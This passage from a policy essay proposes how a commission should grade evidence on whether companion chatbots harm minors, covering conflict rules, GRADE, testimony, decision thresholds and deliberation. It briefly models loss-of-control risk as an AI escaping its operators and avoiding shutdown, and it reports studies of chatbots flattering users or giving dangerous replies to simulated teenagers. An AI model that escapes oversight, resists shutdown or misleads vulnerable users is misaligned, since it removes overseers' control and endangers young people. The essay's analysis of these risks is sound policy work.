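| Money from such companies to the candidate's employer | Past ten years | Publication; no voting seat if it currently pays for the candidate's own work |
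| Office in, or pay from, a group that campaigns on children and technology, and the group's main donors | Past ten years | Publication; no voting seat if current |
| Work as an expert witness in a lawsuit over chatbots, for either side | Past ten years | Publication; no voting seat if current |
| Articles, testimony, interviews, petitions and posts on whether chatbots harm or help minors | No limit | Publication, with links and a one-sentence summary of each position |
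| Research by the candidate that the commission will probably review | No limit | Publication; no part in grading it |
| Estimated probability of harm, and a result that would change it | Current | Confidential; no voting seat if the candidate can name no such result |

Several of these rules are stricter than those of the National Academies. Their 2021 policy ignored any holding worth less than $15,000 and asked for only five years of past ties and public statements. It also exempted research grants awarded on merit without restrictions. POGO wanted the Academies to drop the threshold, ask for ten years of ties and all relevant statements, and end the grant exemption. It also wanted ties from the past ten years to disqualify people unless the Academies publicly justified an exception. That last rule would go too far for AI, where many of the best technical people have worked for one of a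 few large companies. Diversified investment funds should be exempt, since most pension savers own a small part of the companies that make chatbots.

POGO also argued that nobody should serve if a confidentiality agreement prevents them from disclosing a relevant tie. Former employees of AI companies may have signed such agreements, so the statute should let candidates disclose their ties to the selection panel anyway.

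The commission should publish the completed forms, except for the confidential answers, before appointments become final. IARC posts participants' names and a summary of their interests about two months before each meeting. The National Academies allow 20 days for comment on provisional members (*Provide Comments on a Project*). But according to POGO, the announcements usually contained only short biographies, so the public had little to comment on. A month to review the chatbot commission's completed forms would give companies, campaigners and rival researchers time to point out anything missing.

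Recusal, in which a member sits out a particular decision, works well for a committee that considers one product at a time. It would work badly here because someone paid by a chatbot company has a stake in nearly every finding, so the form excludes such people from voting altogether. Recusal still suits narrower matters, such as grading a member's own study. A member who accepts a job with an AI company mid-term should give up the seat. Opinions should never lead to recusal, because a member's view applies to the commission's whole question. The member would have to sit out every vote, which would leave one side short of votes.

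## Setting the rules of evidence before the work starts

Fifteen members with balanced views can still drift towards a convenient answer if they choose their rules of evidence after reading the studies. The 1986 pornography commission left room for this when it judged harm on three tiers without fixing how much evidence each tier needed. The remedy is an evidence protocol that members fix before the review starts. It covers which evidence counts, how to grade it and what the commission may say at each grade.

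### The steps of a protocol

The chatbot commission would begin by publishing its question, with a date, on a public register that its own staff cannot edit. The entry would list the outcomes the commission will study and the smallest effect on each that it will treat as important. For depression, that might be one extra case a year per hundred users. For loneliness, which researchers measure with questionnaires, it might be a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual unit for how much scores vary between people. Without such a figure, one member can call a small effect alarming while another calls it trivial, and no study will settle the argument.

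Next, the protocol names the databases, search terms, languages and dates for the search. Two staff members screen the results separately so that neither can quietly drop a study. The protocol also has to define what counts as one study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on the same trial, so a commission that counted papers would count the same participants twice.

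Different questions call for different types of evidence. Trials and studies that follow users for months can show how much chatbots change loneliness. Scripted tests, in which researchers pose as troubled teenagers, can show how chatbots reply. Trials of therapy apps should be assessed separately, because clinicians design those products to treat particular symptoms. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, rates the evidence for their short-term benefits as stronger than the evidence for companion products, but specific to therapy.

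Staff then prepare a copy of each paper without its authors, institutions, funders or results, and two specialists in research methods grade the design from that copy. Staff remove the results because reviewers tend to rate the same methods higher when they like the result. The blinding will be imperfect, since anyone who follows the field would recognise a four-week trial of ChatGPT with nearly a thousand people. Some grades also depend on results, such as whether several studies agree. For those, the protocol can set numerical cut-offs so that raters don't rely on impressions.

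Members then combine the grades using a rule they have already adopted, and look up the result in a table that shows which result would justify each possible finding.

Some protocols will turn out to contain mistakes, so members need a way to change them openly. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which people gave up AI assistants, is a good example. The researchers had registered an analysis that compared scores at the start and the end, then switched to one that used every survey in between. They listed the change, also ran a version of the start-to-end comparison, and reported that the estimates were similar. A commission should likewise publish any change with its reason, and report what the original rule would have produced.

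### GRADE

The World Health Organization and many medical panels grade evidence with a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Panels use it to rate all the studies of one outcome together, as *ENGINE*, a project on writing medical guidelines, explains. The evidence on chatbots could therefore earn a high rating for loneliness and a low one for self-harm. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs* reprints the definitions of the four levels, which amount to this:

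- High: the true effect is almost certainly close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may well be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is probably substantially different.

Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers watch what people choose to do, traditionally start at low. Raters then take off one or two levels for each of five problems:

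- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies.
- Inconsistency: results that differ between studies for no known reason.
- Indirectness: people, products, comparisons or outcomes that do not match the question.
- Imprecision: too few participants, or a margin of error so wide that its two ends would lead to different decisions.
- Publication bias: signs that unwelcome results stayed in a drawer.

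A rating can go up, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely distortions would have hidden it. For example, if the heaviest chatbot users were the happiest teenagers to begin with and still ended up lonelier than the rest, the true harm would probably be larger than the study found.

GRADE leaves many of the cut-offs to its users. In *The psychological characteristics behind talented soccer players*, reviewers lowered the certainty rating by one level if the evidence covered fewer than 800 participants, and by another if I², a statistic that estimates how much of the variation between studies is more than chance, reached 25%. In *Pulmonary Rehabilitation in SARS-CoV-2*, a review of treatment after COVID-19, the limits were 300 participants and 50%. If several sound trials had 500 participants in total and an I² of 40%, the football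 reviewers would rate the evidence low, while the COVID-19 reviewers could rate it high. Either set of limits is defensible, but a commission member who has already seen the results could choose the set that gives the rating they want.

GRADE also tends to underrate harms that are small for each person but affect many people. Nobody will randomly assign children to years of heavy chatbot use, so most long-term evidence will be observational. GRADE can raise the rating of such evidence when the effect is large. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer can reach a high rating this way, because smoking multiplies the risk more than tenfold. But GRADE normally counts an effect as large only if it at least doubles the risk. A rise in depression from 5% to 6% multiplies the risk by 1.2, so the size of the effect would not raise the rating, even though it would mean 10,000 extra cases a year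 among a million users.

GRADE's developers have partly answered this criticism. Reviewers who assess observational studies with a stricter checklist called ROBINS-I may start them at a high rating, then lower it for each way users and non-users might differ. The chatbot commission should choose this option in its protocol so that an exceptionally careful study of teenagers can end with a moderate rating.

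### IARC's three kinds of evidence

IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, often has to judge substances on which human studies are scarce. Its working groups rate three kinds of evidence separately. They call the evidence from people, and the evidence from laboratory animals, sufficient, limited or inadequate. They call the evidence on mechanisms, such as whether a substance damages DNA, strong, limited or inadequate. Under the agency's 2019 rules, the ratings then combine roughly as follows:

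| Group | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong evidence of the mechanism in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of these: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence on mechanisms. At least one must involve people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
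| 3 | Not classifiable | None of them |

Evidence about mechanisms can also count against a classification. If a chemical causes tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in humans, the animal evidence carries little weight.

The most common criticism of IARC's groups is that they rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also contains tobacco, while estimating that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. Many readers took this to mean bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes.

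Rules about which evidence to admit have also caused trouble. In March 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. IARC admits only publicly available studies, and it had considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. The two bodies were therefore answering somewhat different questions from partly different evidence, though scientists also disagreed over how to interpret some of the evidence they shared.

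Suppose the chatbot commission copied IARC's scheme and used scripted tests in place of animal experiments. For self-harm, it might rate the evidence from young users inadequate and the tests sufficient, and announce that chatbots "possibly" cause self-harm. With GRADE, the same studies would lead it to announce that it had no reliable estimate. For outcomes that researchers can measure in users, the commission should use GRADE and always report the size of the effect. IARC's method of rating different kinds of evidence separately, and fixing in advance how they combine, is more useful for risks that have not yet produced cases.

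### What testimony can establish

Individual cases often prompt an inquiry. Zuromski and colleagues recount the death by suicide in 2025 of a 16-year-old whom a chatbot had discouraged from confiding in his parents. A documented conversation like this proves that such exchanges happen, so a company can no longer argue that its product would never reply that way.

Testimony can also show how a harm unfolds. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Researchers can use this account to form a specific, testable hypothesis that chatbots strengthen false beliefs by agreeing with them.

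But the girl also had a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, a mild fever and a fast heartbeat. Illness or lack of sleep might have caused the episode, and someone slipping into psychosis might send more messages to a chatbot. Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a case with a similar problem in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, where the diagnosis attributes the psychosis to a substance. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, concludes that reports like these can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

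Testimony is even weaker evidence of how often a harm occurs. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 21 classifiable reports on minors, 19 involved a death. That figure reflects which cases reach the news, since journalists rarely write about a teenager who felt worse for a month and then recovered. A collection of articles also lacks the count of users needed to calculate a rate. Only one of the 61 reports with usable information drew on police or medical records, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots.

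Many people never tell anyone about their experiences with AI, good or bad. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told nobody. Companies could quote the same survey, because 92% of those users found the advice at least somewhat helpful. This is also testimony, and it shows that users liked the advice. McBain and colleagues suggest that chatbots' flattery may partly explain why.

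The protocol should accept testimony as evidence that a harm occurs, and of how it occurs, if staff can check the account against a log or record. Testimony should not change the grade of any estimate of how common a harm is or how much chatbots add to it. Drug safety specialists make an exception when a symptom stops after the patient gives up a drug and returns when they resume it. That exception doesn't help here, because self-harm has too many other causes and is too dangerous to risk bringing back.

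### Three problems peculiar to AI

Models change before long studies end. The MIT trial tested GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, and Zhang and colleagues waited about a year between their two surveys of Character.AI users. The commission will never have long-term evidence unless it admits studies of older products, but if it ignores how those products have changed, it will report on versions that no longer exist.

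Studying a trait instead of a product can spare researchers from running another month-long trial for each new model. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of one model to make it more or less inclined to befriend its user. Their five versions ran from −1, which was cold and formal, through 0, the unaltered model, to +1, which expressed emotion and confided in the user. They then scored 100 other models on the same trait and placed the typical 2025 release at about 0.28. Attachment to the chatbot peaked at around 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting. Researchers can place a new model on that curve in an afternoon, but they have to assume that warmth has the same effect when everything else about the model is different.

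The commission would attach each finding to a feature and a date, and run a fixed set of test conversations on every major release. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* shows the basic design. Researchers examined three chatbots' answers in 2023 and the same chatbots' answers in 2024. A finding would stand if a new model scored within the range the original studies covered. Otherwise, the commission would lower its rating of the evidence by one level for indirectness until someone studied the new version. It would have to refresh the tests and keep some secret, because Zuromski and colleagues report that the latest models already score almost perfectly on existing ones.

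Much of the evidence comes from developers. Four of the 11 people who wrote up the MIT trial worked for OpenAI. Their paper was unflattering, linking heavier use to more loneliness, but outsiders cannot know what else a company has found and kept to itself. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also depends on developers for evidence.

The commission should admit a company's study on equal terms with others if the company registered it before collecting data, disclosed every other study it had run on the same question, and let the commission's analysts rerun the analysis under the statutory power to demand records. A study that fails any of these conditions loses a level. The rule has to apply whether the results are damaging or reassuring, because a protocol that counted only the damaging ones would guarantee a finding of harm. Members will be tempted to trust a company's damaging results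 and discount its reassuring ones, since evidence a company offers against its own interest is usually more credible than evidence in its favor.

**Some risks have no past cases to study.** If the commission ever took up loss of control of AI, GRADE would therefore rate the certainty of the evidence "very low" year after year, and the public might read that as reassurance. For such risks, members should break the danger into steps. A system would have to try to escape its operators' control, the safeguards would have to miss the attempt, and the operators would have to be unable to stop it. Members should then estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

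One member might give the three steps leading to a harm probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. Another might give them 90%, 60% and 50%, which multiply to 27%. Comparing the estimates step by step shows where the members disagree and which tests would bear on it. Before each test, members write down how much more likely each result would be if the step were true than if it were false, so that nobody can explain away an unwelcome result. Multiplication can mislead, because a danger may arrive by a route that nobody wrote down, and a long list of steps can make almost anything look improbable. The commission should label these figures as judgements and keep them separate from its measured findings.

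### Grading the chatbot studies

The commission's mandate is to determine how six months or more of regular companionship with a chatbot affects people under 18, compared with little or no such use. Suppose members registered the following table for loneliness before the search. The 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and members use the first row that fits.

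| Finding | Result that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Chatbots increase (or reduce) loneliness | High or moderate certainty, and the whole interval beyond 0.1 standard deviations in that direction |
| Chatbots make little or no difference | High or moderate certainty, and the whole interval smaller than 0.1 in both directions |
| Chatbots may increase (or reduce) loneliness | At least low certainty, and the whole interval on one side of zero |
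| Not known | Anything else |

In an MIT trial, Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an expressive one, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, but everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether it would have fallen anyway. Fang and colleagues themselves point to holidays and the season as possible explanations.

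The study attracted attention for finding that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. A commission member convinced of harm could ask to raise the evidence grade on the grounds that the effect grows with the dose, but participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start but not for what happened to them afterwards. Someone whose month went badly might both feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more.

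Even the comparison between voice and text is less secure than it looks. Voice users were slightly less lonely, but only in an analysis that held daily use constant. The random assignment itself changed daily use, from 4.4 minutes for text to 6.2 for the expressive voice, and holding constant something that the assignment affects can undo the benefit of randomising. The trial counts as an observational study on whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier, and its evidence on that question has a serious risk of bias and very low certainty.

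The trial by Kirk and colleagues has a similar limit. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions on weekdays for four weeks. A warm chatbot and a cold one had nearly the same effect on a combined score for loneliness and social connection (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10). The trial provides good evidence about warmth over a month but little evidence about having no chatbot, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the month-long trial and the comparison group, who used a chatbot only once.

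Two trials come closer to the mandate's comparison. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, but with about 90 people per group it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, four times the size the commission cares about.

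The other is Zhao and colleagues' experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, who gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. Participants saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not detectably change. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who responded.

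About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, whose members stood to earn an $80 bonus instead of $5.71. By a rough calculation, this uneven dropout would cancel the effect only if the people who left the one-day group were about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed in it, assuming that those who left the two-week group resembled those who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could still shrink the effect.

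The members can now grade these two trials together, starting from high:

| Reason | Judgement | Levels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Participants knew their group and rated their own loneliness; uneven dropout in the larger trial | 1 |
| Inconsistency | The smaller trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 | 0 |
| Indirectness | Two or three weeks instead of six months; the larger trial covered adults, 84% of whom used ChatGPT mostly for productivity | 2 |
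| Imprecision | An interval of 0.01 to 0.19 includes both trivial and important effects | 1 |
| Publication bias | Too few trials to judge | 0 |

Four levels below high is off the bottom of the scale, so the certainty is very low and the finding is "not known".

A member could reasonably object that loneliness works much the same at 17 and at 27, and so lower the certainty rating by only one level for indirectness and not at all for imprecision, because the interval excludes zero. The certainty would then be low, and the finding would become "chatbots may increase loneliness". Since two defensible judgements can change the headline, the protocol should settle them before the work starts. It could specify, for example, that evidence from adults loses one level, and that a study lasting less than a quarter of the period in question loses another.

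Observational studies do not fix the problems with the estimate. In the Character.AI study that linked sustained use to lower well-being, 108 of the people who returned had stopped using chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues counted their use as zero. Leaving them out gave consistent results, but that does not account for the majority who never returned. By contrast, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a one-off survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely.

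Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found mostly one-off surveys of adolescents. One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. A survey in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) also links how children use chatbots to their mental health, but cannot show which came first. Under ROBINS-I, these studies start at high certainty, then are marked down for differences between users and non-users, participants dropping out and contradictory findings. Their certainty is also very low.

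There is no evidence on self-harm outcomes to grade, because we lack studies that follow young users over time, but there is evidence about how chatbots reply. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, presented 10 therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers in distress. Zuromski and colleagues describe one such test in which 30% of the chatbots supported a girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and another in which a chatbot gave harmful content to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time. Newer models respond better to direct statements, but still miss hints spread over several messages.

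The commission could therefore report with some confidence that chatbots have given dangerous replies to simulated teenagers, and that it is not known whether chatbots raise rates of self-harm, lower them or have no effect. A trial could give a better answer about loneliness. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, it would need about 1,600 teenagers in each group, before allowing for dropouts. A six-month trial would match the mandate.

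### From a finding to a decision

A ministry cannot always wait for that trial. It also cannot decide what to do from GRADE's levels, because "very low certainty" describes an estimate, not the probability of harm. Each finding should therefore include the members' probability that the harm is real.

The ministry can then use a simple rule. Acting has a cost, *C*, which society pays whether or not the harm is real. If the harm is real, which has probability *p*, acting avoids a loss, *L*. On average, acting gains *p* × *L* and costs *C*, so it is worthwhile when

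*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose that two members, a psychiatrist and an engineer, agree after reading all the evidence that there is a 20% probability that companion chatbots raise the yearly rate of depression by at least one case per hundred users. The proposal is to bar under-16s from using the chatbots. Both members estimate that the ban would avoid a loss of 100 units if the harm is real. The psychiatrist estimates that the ban itself would cause a loss of 10 units, mostly from the nuisance of age checks. The engineer estimates 40, because some lonely teenagers would lose a comfort and others would move to worse products abroad.

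The psychiatrist's threshold for supporting the ban is a 10% probability of harm (10/100), and the engineer's is 40%. At 20%, the ban avoids an expected loss of 20 units. That is more than the 10 units the psychiatrist thinks teenagers would lose under a ban, but less than the engineer's estimate of 40. They therefore disagree about the ban even though they agree about the evidence. Another study of depression would help only if it moved the probability above 40% or below 10%, whereas a study of what teenagers lose under a ban could bring the thresholds together.

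Only the loss the policy would prevent counts toward the threshold. If half of the teenagers got round the ban, the loss avoided would fall to 50 units and both thresholds would double, to 20% and 80%. The psychiatrist would then be exactly undecided. If requiring chatbots to refer users in crisis to a helpline cost one unit and avoided a loss of 20, the threshold would be 5%, and both members would support the requirement on the same weak evidence.

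The formula treats harm as either present or absent, and it requires costs and losses to be measured on one scale, although people disagree about how to compare one teenager's privacy with another's depression. It also leaves out the option of acting now and reversing the decision later. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists reviewing a law's effects after it passes among its principles for legislation. A ban that expires unless such a review supports it does less damage if it proves mistaken, so a lower probability of harm can justify trying it.

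## Deliberating, voting and recording disagreement

After the staff grade the studies, the 15 members turn them into a report, and the order in which they speak, estimate and vote can change the result. In a sensible cycle, members write private estimates, exchange reasons, discuss them, estimate again in private, vote, draft the text and send it to outside reviewers.

### Two rounds of private estimates

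The cycle is based on the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire without meeting. An organiser sends everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and reasons, then asks them to answer again, often several times. This prevents anyone from deferring to the most eminent person on the panel. But experts who never talk may not notice that they have interpreted the question differently.

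IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi procedure that puts a discussion between two rounds of private answers. For each quantity, participants give a low estimate, a high estimate, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the low and high estimates (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*). The organiser then rescales every range to 80% confidence so that people can compare them.

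Suppose a member of the chatbot commission estimates that regular use causes one extra case of depression a year per hundred users, with a range from zero to two, and is 50% confident in the range. Scaling the range to 80% confidence multiplies the distance from the estimate to each end by 80/50, from 1 to 1.6, so the range becomes −0.6 to 2.6. The member can now see that the range includes chatbots preventing some depression, and can change the answer if that looks wrong.

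Participants then see the group's answers side by side without names, question one another's reasons and answer again in private. The organiser averages the second answers, so participants do not have to reach agreement.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The researchers could later check 13 of them. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate. Some of the gain came from correcting simple mistakes. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, admitted the error during the discussion and cut the figure to 0.6, much closer to the true number of 0.14. People's ratings of their own expertise did not predict their accuracy, and groups of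 five to nine did about as well as all 58 combined.

The test had no comparison group, so people may have improved simply by thinking about the questions a second time. The right answers about the reef were also known within months, whereas a commission on chatbots could wait years for an answer, and nobody can yet score estimates about loss of control of AI.

Other procedures differ mainly in how they combine the experts' answers. Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five of them for health care decisions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*. In the Sheffield framework, the experts end by agreeing on a single set of probabilities. Cooke's classical method gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Equal weights are easier to defend on a commission with balanced seats, because weighting by test scores, though attractive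 in principle, could undo the balance.

### Discussion

Discussion can also make a group more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered 63 people in Colorado into ten groups of about six. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and the others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Each person privately recorded an opinion on a global warming treaty, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups then discussed each question and tried to reach a joint answer, and members privately recorded their own opinions again.

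*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports that after deliberating, liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. The Colorado Springs groups began near the middle on the climate treaty and ended up opposed to it. Opinions within each city's groups also became more alike. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers stress that even the anonymous answers shifted, so people were not just going along with their neighbours in public. The likely reason is that groups leaning mostly one way hear mostly arguments for that side.

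Other discussions have had the opposite effect. The political scientist James Fishkin runs "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing material and talks in small moderated groups. According to Colorado Politics (2026), Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40% at one such event. That is only one result, but *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examined 21 of these polls and found no routine or strong polarisation. Fishkin, who has a stake in the method, co-wrote the paper.

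The results are compatible. The Colorado groups were like-minded, had no balanced briefing and were trying to agree on an answer. Fishkin's groups are mixed and don't have to reach a joint verdict. A commission with five members from each camp starts out more like Fishkin's groups, but it loses that advantage if like-minded members do most of their work together. So every working group should include people from all three camps, and nobody should ask for a common position until members have submitted their second estimates.

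Speaking order matters too. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers split votes on an FDA heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, perhaps because they had less chance to persuade colleagues. The chair should draw the speaking order by lot for each topic.

### The vote

Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted aloud in turn, which can lead to what economists call herding. If the first four members vote yes, a fifth who privately leans towards no may reason that four experts are unlikely to be wrong and vote yes as well. The sixth then sees five yes votes, although the fifth vote adds no independent judgement.

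The FDA switched its advisory committees to simultaneous voting on 1 August 2007. Its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) tells chairs to finish the discussion before the vote and to avoid leading questions and double negatives. It generally rules out secret ballots because the public should know what each expert thinks, so someone reads out the names and votes soon after voting ends. Members can then explain their votes.

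The change gave researchers a way to measure herding. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that about half of panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of the votes cast in turn went against the voter's own assessment for this reason. Temporary members were more prone to herding than permanent ones. These figures come from a statistical model of the votes, since nobody recorded members' private views. On a 15-member commission, 9% is between one and two votes, enough to decide a close finding.

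The largest study, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, covers 563 FDA meetings and 1,091 votes from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for changes in the committees and the products. Discussions also covered more subjects, members shared the speaking time more equally, and they put more of their questions to one another. The paper's explanation is that members who can't see how others vote before casting their own votes have to find out beforehand what their colleagues know. By its estimate, broader discussion accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity.

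Decisions may have improved as well. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% of those from before the change later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 3.4% of those from after it. But only 11 drugs left the market, and problems with the newer drugs had had less time to appear. The evidence is stronger for drugs approved without the FDA's most serious warning. About 33% of the older ones later received it, compared with 9% of the newer ones, and a large difference remained after allowing for time on the market.

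Every committee switched to simultaneous voting on the same day, so there is no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. The finding about late speakers also fits poorly with herding, which should push later voters into the majority. Still, the commission should use simultaneous voting because it takes almost no effort and is very unlikely to make a decision worse.

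### Opponents who design a test together

Some disagreements will survive both rounds of estimates. One way to work on them is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing views design a study together, agree beforehand on what each theory predicts and publish the result jointly.

Adversarial collaboration rarely converts anyone. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who championed the method, said in a lecture titled *Adversarial Collaboration* that "People don't change their minds." Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Few had abandoned their theory, but many had come to see when it held and when their opponent's did. One team discovered that its own choice of analysis had partly caused the contradiction. Another participant said that people don't change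 their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These results probably overstate the method's benefits, because 58 of the 87 scholars approached did not take part, and nobody who had dropped out of a collaboration replied.

Recent projects follow the same pattern. *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a joint test by rival researchers of whether political views go with a reluctance to revise beliefs. Conservatives and people at the political extremes were less willing to revise their beliefs, but the effects were very small, so neither side could claim much of a victory. After a large project that tested rival theories of consciousness against each other, Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* judged the theories' main proponents very unlikely to change their minds, but added Kahneman's point that onlookers might. This matters for a commission because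 most of its members are onlookers to any given dispute.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the closest example to an AI commission. The project brought together 22 people, some of them specialists worried about AI and the rest sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one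 point.

This result is discouraging for a commission on loss of control, but it is useful because it suggests that the two sides disagree mostly about what would happen after such a discovery. A commission could ask its members that question directly.

### Reporting disagreement

Members of a commission that must reach consensus can't outvote a colleague who objects, so they have to keep talking and answer the objection. In experiments with mock juries, Hastie and other psychologists found that juries that had to be unanimous deliberated longer and more thoroughly than those that could decide by majority. Governments also find a united report easier to act on. The FDA followed 97.4% of its committees' unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of their majority ones, although unanimous cases are probably also the clearer ones. A united report also gives a company that dislikes a finding no dissenting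 member to quote.

Members often reach consensus by leaving out whatever they disagree about. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because the authors thought too little was known to quantify it. The report noted this omission, but the range was repeated more widely than the caveat. Six years later, the IPCC included some of that ice flow and projected 26 to 82 centimetres. Hemming and colleagues point out that IPCC policy calls for consensus but gives little guidance on how to reach it, so the most persistent member can win.

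A majority report with dissents keeps the disagreement visible. But dissenters can write what they like, as the enormous dissents of 1970 showed, and readers can't easily tell a dispute about evidence from one about morals. The chatbot commission could require each dissent to identify the step in the evidence protocol where the dissenter disagreed with the majority, and what result would settle that disagreement. Dissenters who object to the protocol itself should be free to say so.

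The IPCC also uses two sets of calibrated terms. One expresses probabilities in words: "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" 33% or less. The other rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. This is a great improvement on the 1986 commission, whose members never settled how certain they had to be to say they were "convinced" or "satisfied". But David Budescu and colleagues found, in surveys across 24 countries, that readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

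A single term also can't show whether all 15 people think a harm is 45% likely or about half think it nearly certain and the rest nearly impossible. The simplest remedy is to publish all 15 second-round estimates. Some readers will pick the estimate they like, but they would do the same with dissents.

### Drafting, review and openness

Whoever drafts the report can change a finding without a vote. Two members from opposite camps should therefore draft each chapter together, and the summary should repeat each finding word for word. This rule would catch changes like the 1970 commission's shift from "no evidence to date" to a more categorical claim.

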